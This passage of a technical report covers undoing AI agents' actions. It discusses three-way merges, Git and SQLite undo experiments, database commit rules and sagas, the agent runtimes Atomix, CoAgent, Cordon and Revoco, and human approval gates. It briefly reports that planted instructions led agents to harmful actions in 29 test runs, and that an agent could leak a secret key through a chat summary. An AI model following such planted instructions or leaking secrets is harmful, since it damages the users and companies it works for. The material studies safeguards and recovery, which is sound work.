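| Before the agent's edit | The meeting starts at 10 a.m. | Lunch costs €12. |
| After the agent's edit | The meeting starts at 11 a.m. | Lunch costs €12. |
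| Now | The meeting starts at 11 a.m. | Lunch costs €15. |
| After the merge | The meeting starts at 10 a.m. | Lunch costs €15. |

Git can merge single files the same way its revert command combines versions of a project. The time is 11 a.m. in the agent's version and 10 a.m. in the earlier one, so the merge changes 11 a.m. to 10 a.m. in today's notice. The second paragraph is the same in those two versions, so the merge keeps the new price. GNU's *Merging From a Common Ancestor*, part of the manual for the merge program diff3, describes the calculation as subtracting one version from another and adding the result to a third.

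The merge therefore needs two saved versions, one from before the agent's edit and one from just after it. A runtime that saved only the earlier version could restore the whole file, but it could not detect the colleague's edit or separate it from the agent's.

Now suppose the colleague leaves the price alone and changes the first paragraph to "The meeting starts at 11 a.m. in room 4." A person would see that the corrected line should read "10 a.m. in room 4". The merge program compares whole lines and has no information about what the words mean, so it reports a conflict, as Git did over the edited call to clean_phone. *A Formal Investigation of Diff3* (2007) explains that diff3 divides a text into stable regions, which are the same in all three versions, and unstable regions, where at least one version differs.

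For the same reason, a merge without a conflict can still be wrong, as with the shop's refund page. If the colleague reads that the meeting starts at 11 and writes "Lunch is at 1 p.m., straight after the meeting", the merge will return the meeting to 10 and leave lunch an hour too late. *Verified Three-Way Program Merge* (2018) warns that merge tools can introduce subtle bugs into programs this way. Sousa, Dillig and Lahiri built a tool that tries to prove that a merged program has no new unwanted behaviour, but ordinary documents have no precise rules that such a tool could check.

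A stricter guard can check who has used a result. *DART* (2026) describes a recovery system for agents that work in several steps. The system won't roll back a step once a later, committed step has used its output, even if the output hasn't changed. The check relies on a reviewed description of what each step reads and writes. It would cover use by another step in the same task, but not by a colleague who opens the notice and plans lunch around it.

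### A Git command that undoes the wrong commit

Waghmare and Sufi also tested six tools for Git and SQLite, a small database system that keeps its data in a single file. They ran 16 scenarios with two sample texts each, and within each scenario the two texts gave the same result.

The soft reset, which moves the branch back one commit and leaves the files on disk as they are, worked after an ordinary commit but not, as the first section described, during an unfinished merge. In another scenario, a colleague had added a commit after the agent's:

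1. The agent saves commit A, which contains a mistake.
2. The colleague saves commit B on top of it.
3. Somebody runs the soft reset to undo the agent's commit.
4. The branch moves back from B to A, so the colleague's commit disappears from it and the agent's stays.

The colleague's file was still on disk, so the work was not lost. But the branch no longer contained the file, and anyone who fetched the branch would have received the agent's mistake without the colleague's commit.

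The command worked as designed, because "back one commit" refers to a position in the history, not a particular commit. Brown and Patterson's mail server needed permanent message identifiers to avoid the same problem. If the agent noticed that its commit was still there and ran the reset again, it would make things worse, because the branch would then contain neither commit.

An old edition of Git's manual recommends the revert command for undoing any commit other than the latest. In the experiment, a guard checked whether the agent's commit was still the latest and stopped the undo if it wasn't, which preserved the colleague's commit. A better procedure would then switch to revert, but the experiment did not include that step.

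Another Git test shows that an undo can fail even without a second writer. Git has a staging area, which holds the changes for the next commit, and one of the tools empties it. Adding the file again restored the staging area only if the whole file had been staged. If the user had staged one version and then kept editing, this staged the newer version instead. The user's files were intact, but their selection of what to commit was lost.

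### A database that looks restored

In the SQLite tests, the agent created a table, and the undo dropped it, along with everything in it. When nothing had changed after the table was created, this returned the database to its earlier contents. If the table numbered its rows automatically, SQLite left behind an empty internal table. This does no obvious harm, but it supports the registry's decision to classify the tool as compensable rather than restorable.

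In another scenario, somebody added a row to the new table before the undo, so dropping the table also deleted that row. The database then matched its starting state exactly, and a check comparing the two states would have reported a perfect recovery. If the row were a customer's order, the shop would have no sign of the order. Adding a guard that checked for later rows prevented the deletion.

The tool that changes existing rows gave a more encouraging result, although the registry rates it R4. SQLite makes each change permanent before the tool returns, so the database's rollback command could not undo it. Waghmare and Sufi instead saved the old value and restored it only if the agent's value was still there. If an agent had wrongly changed an hourly rate from 30 to 40, the instruction would be "set this employee's rate to 30 if it is still 40".

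This restored the row when nobody else had worked or when somebody had changed a different row. If somebody had changed the same row, the condition failed and the newer value stayed in place. With a saved value and a suitable condition, even an action listed as irreversible in the registry can be reversible for a while.

### Matching the starting state and keeping later work

The database test separates two checks. One compares the result of the undo with the starting state, and the other looks for the later writer's work. The first check is enough if nobody else has changed anything. Once someone has, a perfect match with the starting state means their work is gone.

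| Undo attempt | Matches the starting state | Removes the agent's change | Keeps the later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the agent's table after somebody has added a row | Yes | Yes | No |
| Soft reset after a colleague's commit | No | No | No |
| Write back an old value after somebody has changed another row | No | Yes | Yes |
| Guard stops the undo | No | No | Yes |

Only the third attempt is a successful undo, and a comparison with the starting state would reject it while accepting the dropped table.

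The better target is e[s] from the planning section, the later work without the agent's action. *Baseline* (2025), a paper on tracking changes to data, uses the same target and concludes that the undo should do nothing if somebody has since overwritten the same value. The conditional SQLite instruction also does nothing in that case.

That is correct if a manager has typed in a new hourly rate of 45, because the agent's 40 no longer matters. But suppose the manager gave the employee a 10% rise, which turned the mistaken 40 into 44. Without the agent's error, the rate would be 33. Because the stored rate is no longer 40, the instruction does nothing and the employee stays overpaid. Software can't distinguish the two cases from the stored number. It needs a record of what the manager asked for, much like the log of requests in Brown and Patterson's mail server.

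*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with agents that modify their own setup, such as their tools and settings. Each of the 300 tasks involved two successive changes, and the undo had to remove the first, keep the second and disturb nothing else.

| What the undo used | Later change in a different part of the setup | Later change in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| A snapshot of the whole setup | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
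| The old values of whatever the first change touched | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| An undo program written by a language model | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

The zeros follow from the design, since restoring a full snapshot always removes the second change. The drop from 300 to 159 is more informative, because the second change never touched the same item as the first, only something in the same list or group of settings. If an agent adds an item to a list and somebody later adds another, restoring the old list removes both.

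The model-written programs did worse than saving the old values, and there was no task in which only the model's program succeeded. Sah and colleagues intended those programs for cases where saving the old values isn't enough, and this test didn't include such cases.

### Drafts in closed browser tabs

In their last set of experiments, which involved no second writer, Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained an unfinished draft and then tried to get the text back. The action was the same each time, but the outcome depended on how the page stored the draft and how the user tried to recover it.

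| Type of editor | Open the page again | Reopen the closed tab |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | Lost | Recovered in Chromium and Firefox, lost in Safari |
| Text box that saves every keystroke | Recovered | Recovered |
| Rich-text editor, nothing saved | Lost | Lost |

The browsers ran under different conditions, so Safari itself may not be the reason for its result. In Chromium and Firefox, the draft in the plain text box was also lost if the browser had restarted. A restart is probably a closing event for such a page, and an agent that closes tabs cannot know when the user will next restart the browser.

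The registry labels closing the browser as R3, and a reviewer rated it R4. Either rating can be right, depending on the page, but both are too strict for a page that saves every keystroke.

### Uncertain labels and few saved approvals

The full registry covers 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. Waghmare and Sufi translated the MCP hints into their five classes and could compare the results with the registry's classes for 481 tools. The two differed for 118 tools. The class based on the hints was stricter for 85 of these and more lenient for 33, including ten tools classed as having no effect under the hints but as irreversible in the registry. The translation never produces R2, because MCP has no hint for compensation.

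However, the registry's labels are drafts. One of the two authors reviewed a selection of them with AI assistance and agreed with 75 of the 148 that received a rating. The reviewer agreed with only one of the 31 R1 labels, and moved 15 of the other tools to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4. A gate that used the registry's labels would let an agent use, without asking, 30 tools that the reviewer placed in stricter classes. The review is weak evidence about the correct labels, because the reviewer saw suggested answers and approved some in batches, but it does show that even people who know the definitions can disagree about what counts as restorable.

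The classes also saved reviewers no work when Waghmare and Sufi applied them to recorded agent runs. Across 1,209 runs without an attack, a gate that used the classes would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule based on whether a call reads or writes. Saving the earlier state of files, so that more edits could count as restorable, removed one approval request. About 95% of the requests came from simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, where the two rules required approval equally often. The runs included no software development, where saved versions are common and the classes might spare reviewers more work.

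The gate did better than the read/write rule on security. In 29 runs, planted instructions had led the agent to take a harmful action that the researchers could identify. The gate would have required confirmation for all 29 actions, and the read/write rule for 18. But this difference disappeared when the researchers counted web reads as ordinary reads rather than as a possible way to leak data.

The released software includes the classifier but not the safe undo procedures. The guards, merges and conditional updates were part of the test setup, so a company would have to build its own.

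### Simultaneous edits and expired copies

In all of these experiments, the later writer had finished before the undo began. In practice, a colleague might save a new version after a guard has checked that the file is unchanged but before it restores the old one. The conditional database instruction should avoid this, since it checks and writes in one operation, but Waghmare and Sufi did not test it with simultaneous writers.

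*Cassette-Editor* (2026), which describes a video editor shared by people and an agent, prevents such collisions with a lock. While the agent is working, the editor blocks manual edits and undo commands. To remove an earlier step without losing later ones, the agent looks up the document as it was before that step and writes a new edit. The lock is safe, but people have to wait for the agent to finish or pause before they can edit.

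The experiments also did not test what happens when the saved copies expire. Claude Code, for example, creates a checkpoint at every user prompt and keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session, according to Anthropic's documentation. It deletes a session's snapshots about 30 days after saving the last one, unless the user changes that setting. After that, trying to return to a checkpoint can fail without restoring any files.

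A gate could look up the 30-day age limit in advance, but how soon a user reaches the 100-checkpoint limit depends on how many prompts they send. Someone who sends 50 prompts a day will start to lose the earliest checkpoints on the third day, so rewinding may no longer undo a mistake from the first morning, even with about four weeks left before the age limit. Claude Code's checkpoints also leave out files that the agent changes through shell commands, so there may be no saved copy for undoing those edits.

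## Holding back dependent work until an action is settled: Atomix and CoAgent

The guards and merges in the November 2026 experiments deal with a colleague's later work once it exists. Databases have long used a different approach, in which no work becomes final until everything it relied on is final. Three systems from 2026, Atomix, CoAgent and Cordon, apply versions of this idea to AI agents.

### Recoverable schedules

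A database groups related reads and writes into a transaction, which takes effect entirely or not at all. A program ends a transaction by committing it, which makes its effects permanent, or by aborting it, which removes them. *Concurrency Control and Recovery in Database Systems* (Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman, 1987) gives the example of a cash machine, which should not pay out money until the bank's database can no longer abort the withdrawal. Commit is a form of settlement, the point at which a system treats an action's effects as final and no longer provides a way to undo them.

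A database aborts a transaction by restoring each value to what it would have been if the transaction had never run (the e[s] of the planning section). But another transaction may already have read one of the changed values. Suppose a hotel room costs €80 a night. Transaction T1 lowers the price to €60, and transaction T2 reads the price and writes a quote for three nights. T1 then aborts because of an error in a later step. The consequences depend on the order of events.

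| Order of events | Consequence |
|---|---|
| T1 writes €60, T2 reads it and writes a quote for €180, T1 aborts | The database restores €80 and must abort T2 as well, which removes the quote |
| The same, but T2 commits before T1 aborts | The database must either keep a quote that uses a cancelled price or withdraw a quote it has guaranteed |
| T1 writes €60, T2 waits, T1 aborts, T2 reads €80 and writes a quote for €240 | T2 is unaffected |

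A cascading abort occurs when T1's abort forces T2 to abort too. A schedule is the order in which the database runs the steps of several transactions. It is recoverable if each transaction commits only after every transaction it read from has committed. T2's early commit breaks this rule. If the database had delayed that commit, it could still have removed the quote, because it would not yet have guaranteed to anyone that the quote was final.

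Cascades can spread to any number of transactions, and the database has to record which transaction read from which. Designers therefore usually avoid cascades by making T2 wait before it reads the price.

Inside a database, this rule resolves the objection to approval gates. Other transactions may come to depend on one that is still running, but none of them can commit before it does, so the database can still undo them all. This protection ends when the transaction commits, typically within milliseconds, once all the steps have run, whether or not €60 was the right price. If the hotel's manager notices the mistake the next day, T1 has already committed, and so have the transactions that read its price.

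The rule also doesn't cover dependencies that pass through a person. Bernstein and colleagues describe a user who reads one transaction's output on a screen and bases the input to another transaction on it. The database has no record of this dependency, so it can't abort the second transaction if the first one fails. It can prevent the problem by hiding all output until commit, but not if the transaction needs an answer partway through, as when a user must see a price before accepting or refusing it.

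### Sagas

Waiting is tolerable when transactions are short, but *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) deals with transactions that run long enough to hold up shorter ones. A saga splits a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, and the database may run other transactions in between. If a step fails, the database runs compensating transactions for the steps that succeeded. A saga that books a holiday might commit the flight booking, then the hotel, then the car. If no car is available, it cancels the hotel and the flight.

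Other programs can read the result of each step in a saga as soon as the step commits. If a sales report counts the hotel booking before the saga cancels it, the report will be wrong, and nothing in the saga will correct it. Sagas shorten waits but lose the protection of a recoverable schedule. Microsoft's guidance for software developers still lists these early reads among the problems of sagas, along with lost updates, where one saga overwrites another's change.

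Compensation can also fail. According to *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, a compensating transaction must finish once it has started, since aborting it makes no sense. But if the hotel's cancellation service is offline, the program can only keep trying or ask a person to call.

### How Atomix settles a booking

Most agent frameworks settle actions even earlier than a saga does. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Atomix* that these frameworks treat each tool call as final when the tool returns its result. Their runtime, Atomix, separates running a call from settling it.

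In the paper's example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car and then sends a confirmation email. If the flight reservation fails, the traveller doesn't need the rest, so Atomix groups the four calls into one transaction. It handles each call according to the class a developer has assigned to it.

| Class | When the call runs | What the agent gets back | What happens on abort | Example |
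|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, sometimes at a cost | At once | The provider's real answer | Atomix compensates for it | Holding a refundable flight, or reserving a hotel that charges a cancellation fee |
| Bufferable | At commit | A notice that the change is waiting | Atomix discards it | Writing a local file |
| Irreversible | At commit | A notice that the call is in a queue | Atomix discards it | Sending the confirmation email |

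Atomix has an advantage over a saga here because it can still cancel the unsent email, whereas a saga can't recall an email it has already sent.

Atomix must then establish when it can safely commit, which takes three steps:

1. Scopes: for each call, a piece of code called an adapter records which resources the call reads or may change, such as a particular reservation.
2. Sealing: once every call has returned, the orchestrator, the program that coordinates the agents, seals the transaction. If a further read or change arrives after that, Atomix aborts the transaction.
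3. Frontiers: Atomix numbers transactions in order, and every resource has a frontier, which is also a number. The orchestrator raises a resource's frontier to e only when all transactions numbered below e that touch the resource have committed or aborted.

A sealed transaction T with number e(T) may commit only when

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r in its scopes.

Suppose transaction 5 is moving a traveller's reservation to another date, and transaction 7 is about to email a confirmation of the same reservation. Even if transaction 7 finishes its calls first, Atomix holds the email until transaction 5 is done, because the reservation's frontier stays below 7 until then. Transaction 6 concerns a different customer, so it delays neither. If transaction 5 changes the date after transaction 7 has read it, Atomix aborts transaction 7 and runs it again with the new date.

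Among transactions that go through Atomix, this has much the same effect as a recoverable schedule. No transaction settles while an earlier one could still change something the later one relied on.

### Tests with faults and unwanted emails

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on 30 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark that Kang and colleagues used. Each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. In one type of fault, the tool made the change but its response got lost, so the agent could not tell whether to retry. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task and left no duplicates, stray effects or failed compensations.

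Atomix reached 57% clean success (17 of 30 tasks). Checkpoint replay, which restores the agent's saved state and repeats the calls, reached 53% (16 of 30), a statistical tie. The two also tied in a larger comparison with 114 runs and fewer faults. The other six methods, including a saga, reached between 0% and 7%. Atomix therefore has no demonstrated advantage over the simpler checkpoint replay for recovery alone.

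The difference appears with irreversible actions. In another test, a workflow queued an email and then had to abort because a tool failed, the agent chose a different plan, its information went out of date, a final check rejected the result, or time ran out. Each method had 500 chances to send an email it should have withheld.

| Method | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transactions | 500 |
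| Saga | 400 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 |

All the methods sent the 500 emails they should have, so Atomix did not succeed simply by blocking everything. Two older transaction methods also sent no unwanted emails but needed about 50 and 30 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. The last row shows how much depends on the developer's classification, which is fixed in advance like the classes in *Revisable by Design*.

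In all five cases, the reason to abort arose before commit. Atomix does not itself check whether a booking is sensible. In a separate experiment, it committed all 22 transactions with invalid content, and stopped them only after the researchers added a check for this. If an agent books a holiday for the wrong month and every call succeeds, Atomix will settle the booking and send the confirmation.

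### Outsiders can see reversible actions at once

Atomix runs reversible calls immediately, so the hotel sees the reservation before the transaction commits. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe it as a tradeoff for working with providers who have not changed their systems. Atomix can make its own later transactions wait, but it cannot control what anyone else does with the reservation.

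Suppose the agent reserves a hotel's last room at 10:00, the flight booking fails at 10:05, and Atomix cancels the room. In those five minutes, the hotel turned away another guest, who booked elsewhere. The cancellation worked, but the hotel may have lost a sale. In database terms, the guest read an uncommitted write and then committed, and nobody can abort the guest's decision.

The agent's side may lose money too. If the hotel keeps a cancellation fee, Atomix marks the effect as unresolved and reports it to the operator. Limiting the total of these fees would require a further mechanism, such as a cumulative budget.

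The developer can influence how long outsiders are exposed by choosing which calls to group into one transaction. A transaction that covers a whole trip can hold the email back until everything has succeeded, but it keeps the hotel reservation provisional for longer. If each booking is its own transaction, the runtime settles it quickly but can't cancel it when a later booking fails. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest grouping the calls in one phase of an agent's work, more than a single call but less than a long workflow.

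### A faulty setting that spread in two seconds

When an agent's information goes out of date, Atomix aborts the transaction and retries it. That can waste minutes of the agent's work when only one detail has changed. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the agents continue and notifies them of what has changed.

Their main example is a run they measured on Kubernetes, a system for running software across a group of machines. In Kubernetes, a deployment specifies which image, or packaged version of a program, to run. A faulty update had left three deployments with the wrong image, and agent A had to find and repair them. Agent B had to prepare a canary for geo, one of the affected services. The canary was a trial copy that would later receive a small share of real traffic.

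Agent A listed the deployments before the canary existed. At 4.5 seconds, agent B read geo's image, which was still the faulty one. At 6.1 seconds, agent B created the canary with the same image, and at 8.2 seconds agent A repaired the three deployments on its list. Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the faulty image. Agent A listed the canary in its final check but treated it as unrelated to the incident. Nothing raised an alarm, because the canary would not run until the next release.

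Agent A's repair in effect undid the faulty update, but the canary, which depended on that update, had appeared about two seconds earlier. Restoring the original value did not correct the canary's copy. If either agent had finished before the other began, the canary would have ended up with the right image. Giving each agent its own objects to edit would not have helped, because agent A changed only existing deployments and agent B only created a new one.

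### Notices instead of restarts

CoAgent ranks the agents when they start, in this case A before B, and is designed to produce the result they would have reached by working one after the other in that order. Each tool declares what it reads and changes. If agent A changes something that agent B has already read, CoAgent sends agent B a notice with the new value. Agent B then judges whether the change matters and, if so, corrects only the steps that relied on the old value.

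Notices go only from a higher-ranked agent to a lower-ranked one. Without this rule, two agents could keep responding to each other's changes forever. For example, if one had to set x to half of y and the other had to set y to half of x, every correction by one would require a correction by the other.

Lyu and colleagues ran the Kubernetes case again under several methods.

| Method | Total time | Canary's image | Extra work for agent B |
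|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Correct | None |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | Faulty | None |
| Locks on everything an agent reads or changes | 53.1 s | Correct | Restarted after the two agents blocked each other |
| Restart after a conflict | 63.7 s | Correct | Repeated about 32 s of work |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Correct | Changed the canary's image with one call |

With CoAgent, agent B corrected the canary 6.4 seconds after agent A repaired geo.

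They also tested ten workloads, five from an office-work benchmark and five from a benchmark for repairing computer clusters, with ten trials each. The original tasks did not interfere with one another, so the researchers wrote a conflicting task for a second agent in each workload. Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended in a correct state. CoAgent came within 5% of the correctness of running the agents one at a time, and it was 1.4 times as fast while processing 15% more text. Locking was only 4% faster than running them one at a time, while restarting was 7% slower and processed 83% more text.

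The shortfall in correctness came from five of the 100 trials, in which an agent misjudged whether a notice mattered. The agents ran on an inexpensive model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to make fewer such errors. Every workload was designed to contain a conflict, so the results measure how well each method handles conflicts but not how often agents run into them.

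### Undo data that disappears at commit

CoAgent uses notices to correct agents' information, but it sometimes has to undo a write as well. If agent B changes an object and higher-ranked agent A changes it afterwards, the two writes are in the wrong order. CoAgent can then undo agent B's write, apply agent A's, and then reapply agent B's.

Many writes destroy the information needed to undo them, so CoAgent prepares to undo each write before running it. Each tool that changes something has three parts. For a tool that deletes a database, "prepare" saves a copy of the database's structure and rows, "exec" deletes the database, and "reverse" rebuilds it from the copy.

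Some actions, such as sending an external email or making a payment, have no inverse. CoAgent refuses these calls until every higher-ranked agent has finished entirely and committed, then notifies the waiting agent that it may go ahead. Atomix holds an email for a similar reason, but it waits only for earlier work on the same resources.

When an agent's session commits, CoAgent deletes the saved copies, so settlement itself ends the chance to undo an action by restoring them. If an agent deletes the wrong database in the afternoon and its session commits a few minutes later, the copy will be gone by the time somebody looks for the database the next morning.

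A company could use more storage to keep the copies for longer, but that would solve only part of the problem. While the agents are working, CoAgent can undo later writes because each has its own inverse. A week later, the same object may contain changes by people and programs that never prepared an inverse. Undoing the agent's action then requires the guards and merges from the earlier experiments, or a log for rewinding and replaying people's work.

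CoAgent also could not undo the faulty update in the Kubernetes case. The update happened before either agent started, so CoAgent had no inverse for it, and agent A had to search for the affected deployments.

### Hiding changes until the whole task commits

CoAgent changes the live system immediately, as Atomix does with reversible calls. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps even local changes in a shadow copy of the agent's files, where only the agent can read its edits. It holds messages and other external actions in an outbox. When the task is complete, Cordon checks everything together, then either applies the changes to the real files and releases the outbox, or discards it all.

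If an agent edits a shared report this way, colleagues cannot build on the new version until the task commits. They could still edit the old version in the meantime, so their changes might conflict with the agent's at the end.

Checking a whole task also catches problems that don't show up in any single call. In one of the paper's examples, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message for the team's chat channel. Each step looks reasonable, but the message may reveal the key. Cordon records which results went into each message, so its final check can trace the summary back to the logs. The researchers designed 45 workflows to contain such risks. Cordon stopped all of them before commit, while rules modelled on existing defences stopped 14.

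In 15 trials of scripted failures within a task, Cordon completely rolled back the agent's changes in a median of about 4 milliseconds, and the task could resume every time. Git's restore and reset commands left behind files that Git was not tracking, and the task could not resume in any of the 15 trials. Resetting and then deleting the untracked files worked in 12. But each rollback came directly after the failed step, so these trials had almost no detection delay.

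Chen and colleagues write that local changes are recoverable "only within the transaction scope that contains them". After commit, Cordon no longer provides a way to undo an edit to a private draft, even if nobody has opened the draft and it could easily be restored. Settlement and the loss of reversibility are therefore separate events. A system can settle an action that people could still undo for months, and with Atomix, a hotel can act on a reservation well before the system settles it.

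### The price of waiting

All three systems settle an action when the agents' work is complete and passes any checks the developer has supplied. None of them waits until a person has had time to notice a mistake, although a developer could add a human review before commit. In Cordon's tests, approving every risky task raised the average time by 22.7%, from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds. The 45 workflows produced 45 approval requests, so a reviewer would make about one decision per task instead of one per call, and would see all of the task's effects when deciding. The hours-long waits in the code-review study suggest that real reviewers would take far longer.

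Other work has to stop during such a wait or continue with old information. If the runtime held the exchange-rate file that the agent created at 4 p.m. until an accountant checked it at nine the next morning, the company would send its forty invoices 15 hours late. If the rates are wrong on one day in fifty, the company would delay 2,000 invoices to avoid correcting 40. That might be sensible for invoices of a million euros each, but hardly for small ones.

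Waits also get longer when many agents share a resource. Atomix reduces waiting by tracking each resource separately. When 64 agents worked on unrelated resources, a single lock for all of them caused an average wait of 2.4 seconds per task, while Atomix caused none. Agents that need the same resource must still queue, and one that hangs can hold up those behind it until the orchestrator stops waiting for it. If the others were let through early, their actions could commit in the wrong order. This happened to all 200 transactions in a test where Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately raised a frontier too soon.

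Some actions lose their value if they wait, like the webhook messages that expired during GitHub's pause in 2018. An agent may also need the result of an action before it can continue. If it emails a supplier to ask for a price, it can't get the price while the email is in a queue. The runtime has to release the email before the transaction commits, just as a database has to show a user the output that the user's next answer depends on.

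A company can make its own programs wait, but usually not its customers, its suppliers or people who read its website. Some outsiders do agree to wait, such as an airline that offers a refundable hold, which reserves the seat without treating the sale as final. Some computer services offer a similar arrangement called Try-Confirm-Cancel, in which the provider first reserves something and later confirms or cancels it. Ordinary email servers and most web services offer nothing like this. If an Atomix transaction has to send two emails and the second fails permanently, the first has already gone out, and Atomix can only record which one was sent and report it to the operator.

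## Tracking undo windows and capping unrecoverable loss: Revoco and the irreversibility budget

Atomix, CoAgent and Cordon can undo an agent's work only until it commits. *Revoco*, a small open-source project from 2026, covers the period after the commit. Its developer calls reversibility a "perishable asset" and objects to labelling an action reversible once and never checking again. The software stores a plan for undoing each action, tracks when the plan will stop working, and tests whether it still works.

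Revoco is one developer's project, and its results come almost entirely from simulated scenarios. Its design deserves attention because it covers the loss of undo windows in more detail than the other agent runtimes do.

### Planning the undo before the action

Revoco sits between an agent and a company's software, and handles each call in four steps:

1. It classifies the call and checks it against the company's rules, which can require human approval for anything irreversible or unknown.
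2. It saves whatever state an undo would need and writes the undo plan.
3. If the remaining checks pass, the company's own software carries out the call.
4. That software reports the result, and Revoco adds details such as the payment number to the plan.

Revoco has to save the old value before the action runs because the action may destroy it, which is also why Lyu and colleagues gave CoAgent's tools a "prepare" step. For example, an agent might replace a supplier's bank account number in SAP, a widely used accounting and purchasing system. According to SAP support notes cited by Revoco's developer, the change log can omit changes to suppliers' bank details, so the saved copy may be the only record of the old number. Revoco includes undo instructions for 91 operations, and 39 of them are recoverable only because it saves the earlier state.

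Some plans have several steps. To reverse an SAP payment that has already cleared an invoice, the company must void the payment, reset the clearing and post a reversal, in that order. If a detail is missing or saving failed, the action may go ahead with a plan that nobody can carry out. The developer calls this a phantom rollback and considers it the most dangerous state, because the company wrongly believes it can undo the action.

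The class of a call can also depend on the company's settings. If an agent deletes a file from Amazon's S3 storage service, the company can recover it only if versioning is on. Revoco checks such conditions just before the call, as Kang and colleagues do in *POLAR*, and lowers the class if they don't hold.

### Windows that close with an event

Waghmare and Sufi's registry has an optional field for an undo window. Revoco goes further by letting a window end with an event instead of at a fixed time. In its instructions for the personnel software Workday, staff can rescind a change until payroll runs. In its instructions for SAP, they can reverse an accounting document while its accounting period is open.

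Suppose an agent sets an employee's hourly rate too high on Monday, and payroll is due on Wednesday. The University of Texas at Austin, which uses Workday, tells staff in its *Rescind Transaction Guidance* to request a rescind before payroll runs. Support staff can still rescind the change afterwards, but they have to update several university systems by hand. The same applies if a request is still in progress when payroll runs. If a rescind takes a day, staff therefore have to request it by Tuesday to avoid the manual updates.

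Once the employee has the money, the company can reverse the payment itself. According to Workday's *Reverse a Completed Payroll Calculation*, this works until somebody reconciles the payroll with the bank statement. A later payment can block the reversal sooner. If the employee already has an on-demand payment for the next pay period, staff must cancel that payment or wait for the next period to begin. Workday can detect that the later payment depends on the earlier one because both are in the same system. A successful reversal compensates for the original payment without erasing it, since both entries stay on the books.

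SAP's undo windows follow the accounting calendar. SAP's *Allowed posting period error when reversing supplier invoice (MIRO)* explains that the materials part of the system accepts entries in at most three periods at once: the current period, the last period of the previous financial year and, if the company allows it, the period just before the current one. If an agent enters a wrong invoice in September and somebody finds it in December, SAP will reject a reversal dated in September. The company can instead make an opposite entry in an open period, after checking with its finance team.

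| Closing event | Repair before the event | Repair after the event |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll runs | Rescind the new hourly rate | Rescind it more slowly and update several systems by hand |
| Somebody reconciles the payroll with the bank statement | Reverse the payment in Workday | Recover the money in some other way, such as from later pay |
| The materials period closes in SAP | Reverse the invoice | Make an opposite entry in an open period |

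In each row, the event makes the action harder to reverse but not impossible to repair. A record that lists undo windows only as open or closed would leave out this difference, which matters when deciding whether the action needed approval.

People can sometimes reopen an undo window. In SAP, a program can't cancel a customer's billing document after the period has closed, but the company can reopen the period and try again. For supplier invoices linked to a purchase order or to materials, however, SAP's *Supplier Invoice Reversal not Possible Due to Closed MM Posting Period* rules out both reopening the period and switching off the check. So two documents that look similar to an agent can have different undo windows.

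Revoco can't detect on its own whether payroll has run, so the company has to write code that checks its own systems for each such condition. That is feasible for payroll runs and accounting periods, which leave a record. But Revoco's documentation describes no way to track dependents, so the exchange-rate file from the planning section would still count as recoverable after the invoicing program had emailed forty customers.

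A company can also postpone the closing event. SAP lets users "park" an accounting document, which saves it without posting it to the accounts. If agents may only park documents and a person posts them, the agent's work stays fully reversible until posting. Revoco's developer considers this the improvement in the instructions that takes the least effort. As with npm's staging queue, the weakness is that the person still has to notice the error.

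### Drills that re-test an undo

An undo can stop working even if nobody touches the action's result, for example because a software upgrade has changed the commands the undo uses. Revoco therefore runs recovery drills. A drill carries out the real action on a disposable test object, runs the undo and compares the object with its earlier state. The comparison catches an undo that reports success but restores nothing.

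If a drill fails or its result is too old, Revoco stops treating the action as reversible, and the company's rules can then send the next such call to a human. Drills can lower an action's class but not raise it. Revoco schedules a new drill once 80% of the allowed time has passed, which is day 24 for a 30-day limit. If an upgrade breaks the undo on day 10, agents could keep skipping approval for two weeks because Revoco still treats the action as reversible. The developer therefore advises companies to re-test after every upgrade. Time when Revoco is switched off also counts towards the limit, since an upgrade may have happened then.

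*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly recommends a tested recovery procedure for agents that modify themselves, rather than an informal instruction to restore an earlier version. The scale of the test also matters. GitHub tested restores daily, but those tests had never included rebuilding a whole cluster.

A drill also leaves out other people, since nobody edits the test object or relies on it between the action and the undo. The drill therefore checks the planning definition, π[a[s]] = s, on a live system. It can show that the command for restoring an hourly rate still works after an upgrade, but not that restoring last week's rate will put things right for an employee who has already been paid.

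### Five actions and the next window to close

Revoco's "horizon" report shows how much time people have left to undo an agent's recent actions. Of the five actions in the sample report, three are recoverable, one was never undoable, and one is "broken", meaning it has an undo plan that cannot run. The next undo window closes in 4.0 minutes. The sample doesn't describe the actions, so the ones below are invented to fit it.

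| Action | Means of undoing it | Status now |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a price in a sale that hasn't opened | Restore the old price before the sale opens in 4 minutes | Recoverable |
| Raising an hourly rate | Rescind the change before payroll runs in 48 hours | Recoverable |
| Moving a folder to the trash | Move it back within 30 days | Recoverable |
| Emailing a customer | None | Never undoable |
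| Overwriting a supplier's address | Restore the old address, but saving it failed | Broken |

The report shows that 3 of 5 actions, or 60%, are recoverable. If nobody acts within four minutes, that falls to 2 of 5, and the next deadline is the payroll run. Revoco lists actions whose undo window has closed separately from those that could never be undone, which helps a company see which ones needed faster review and which needed approval beforehand.

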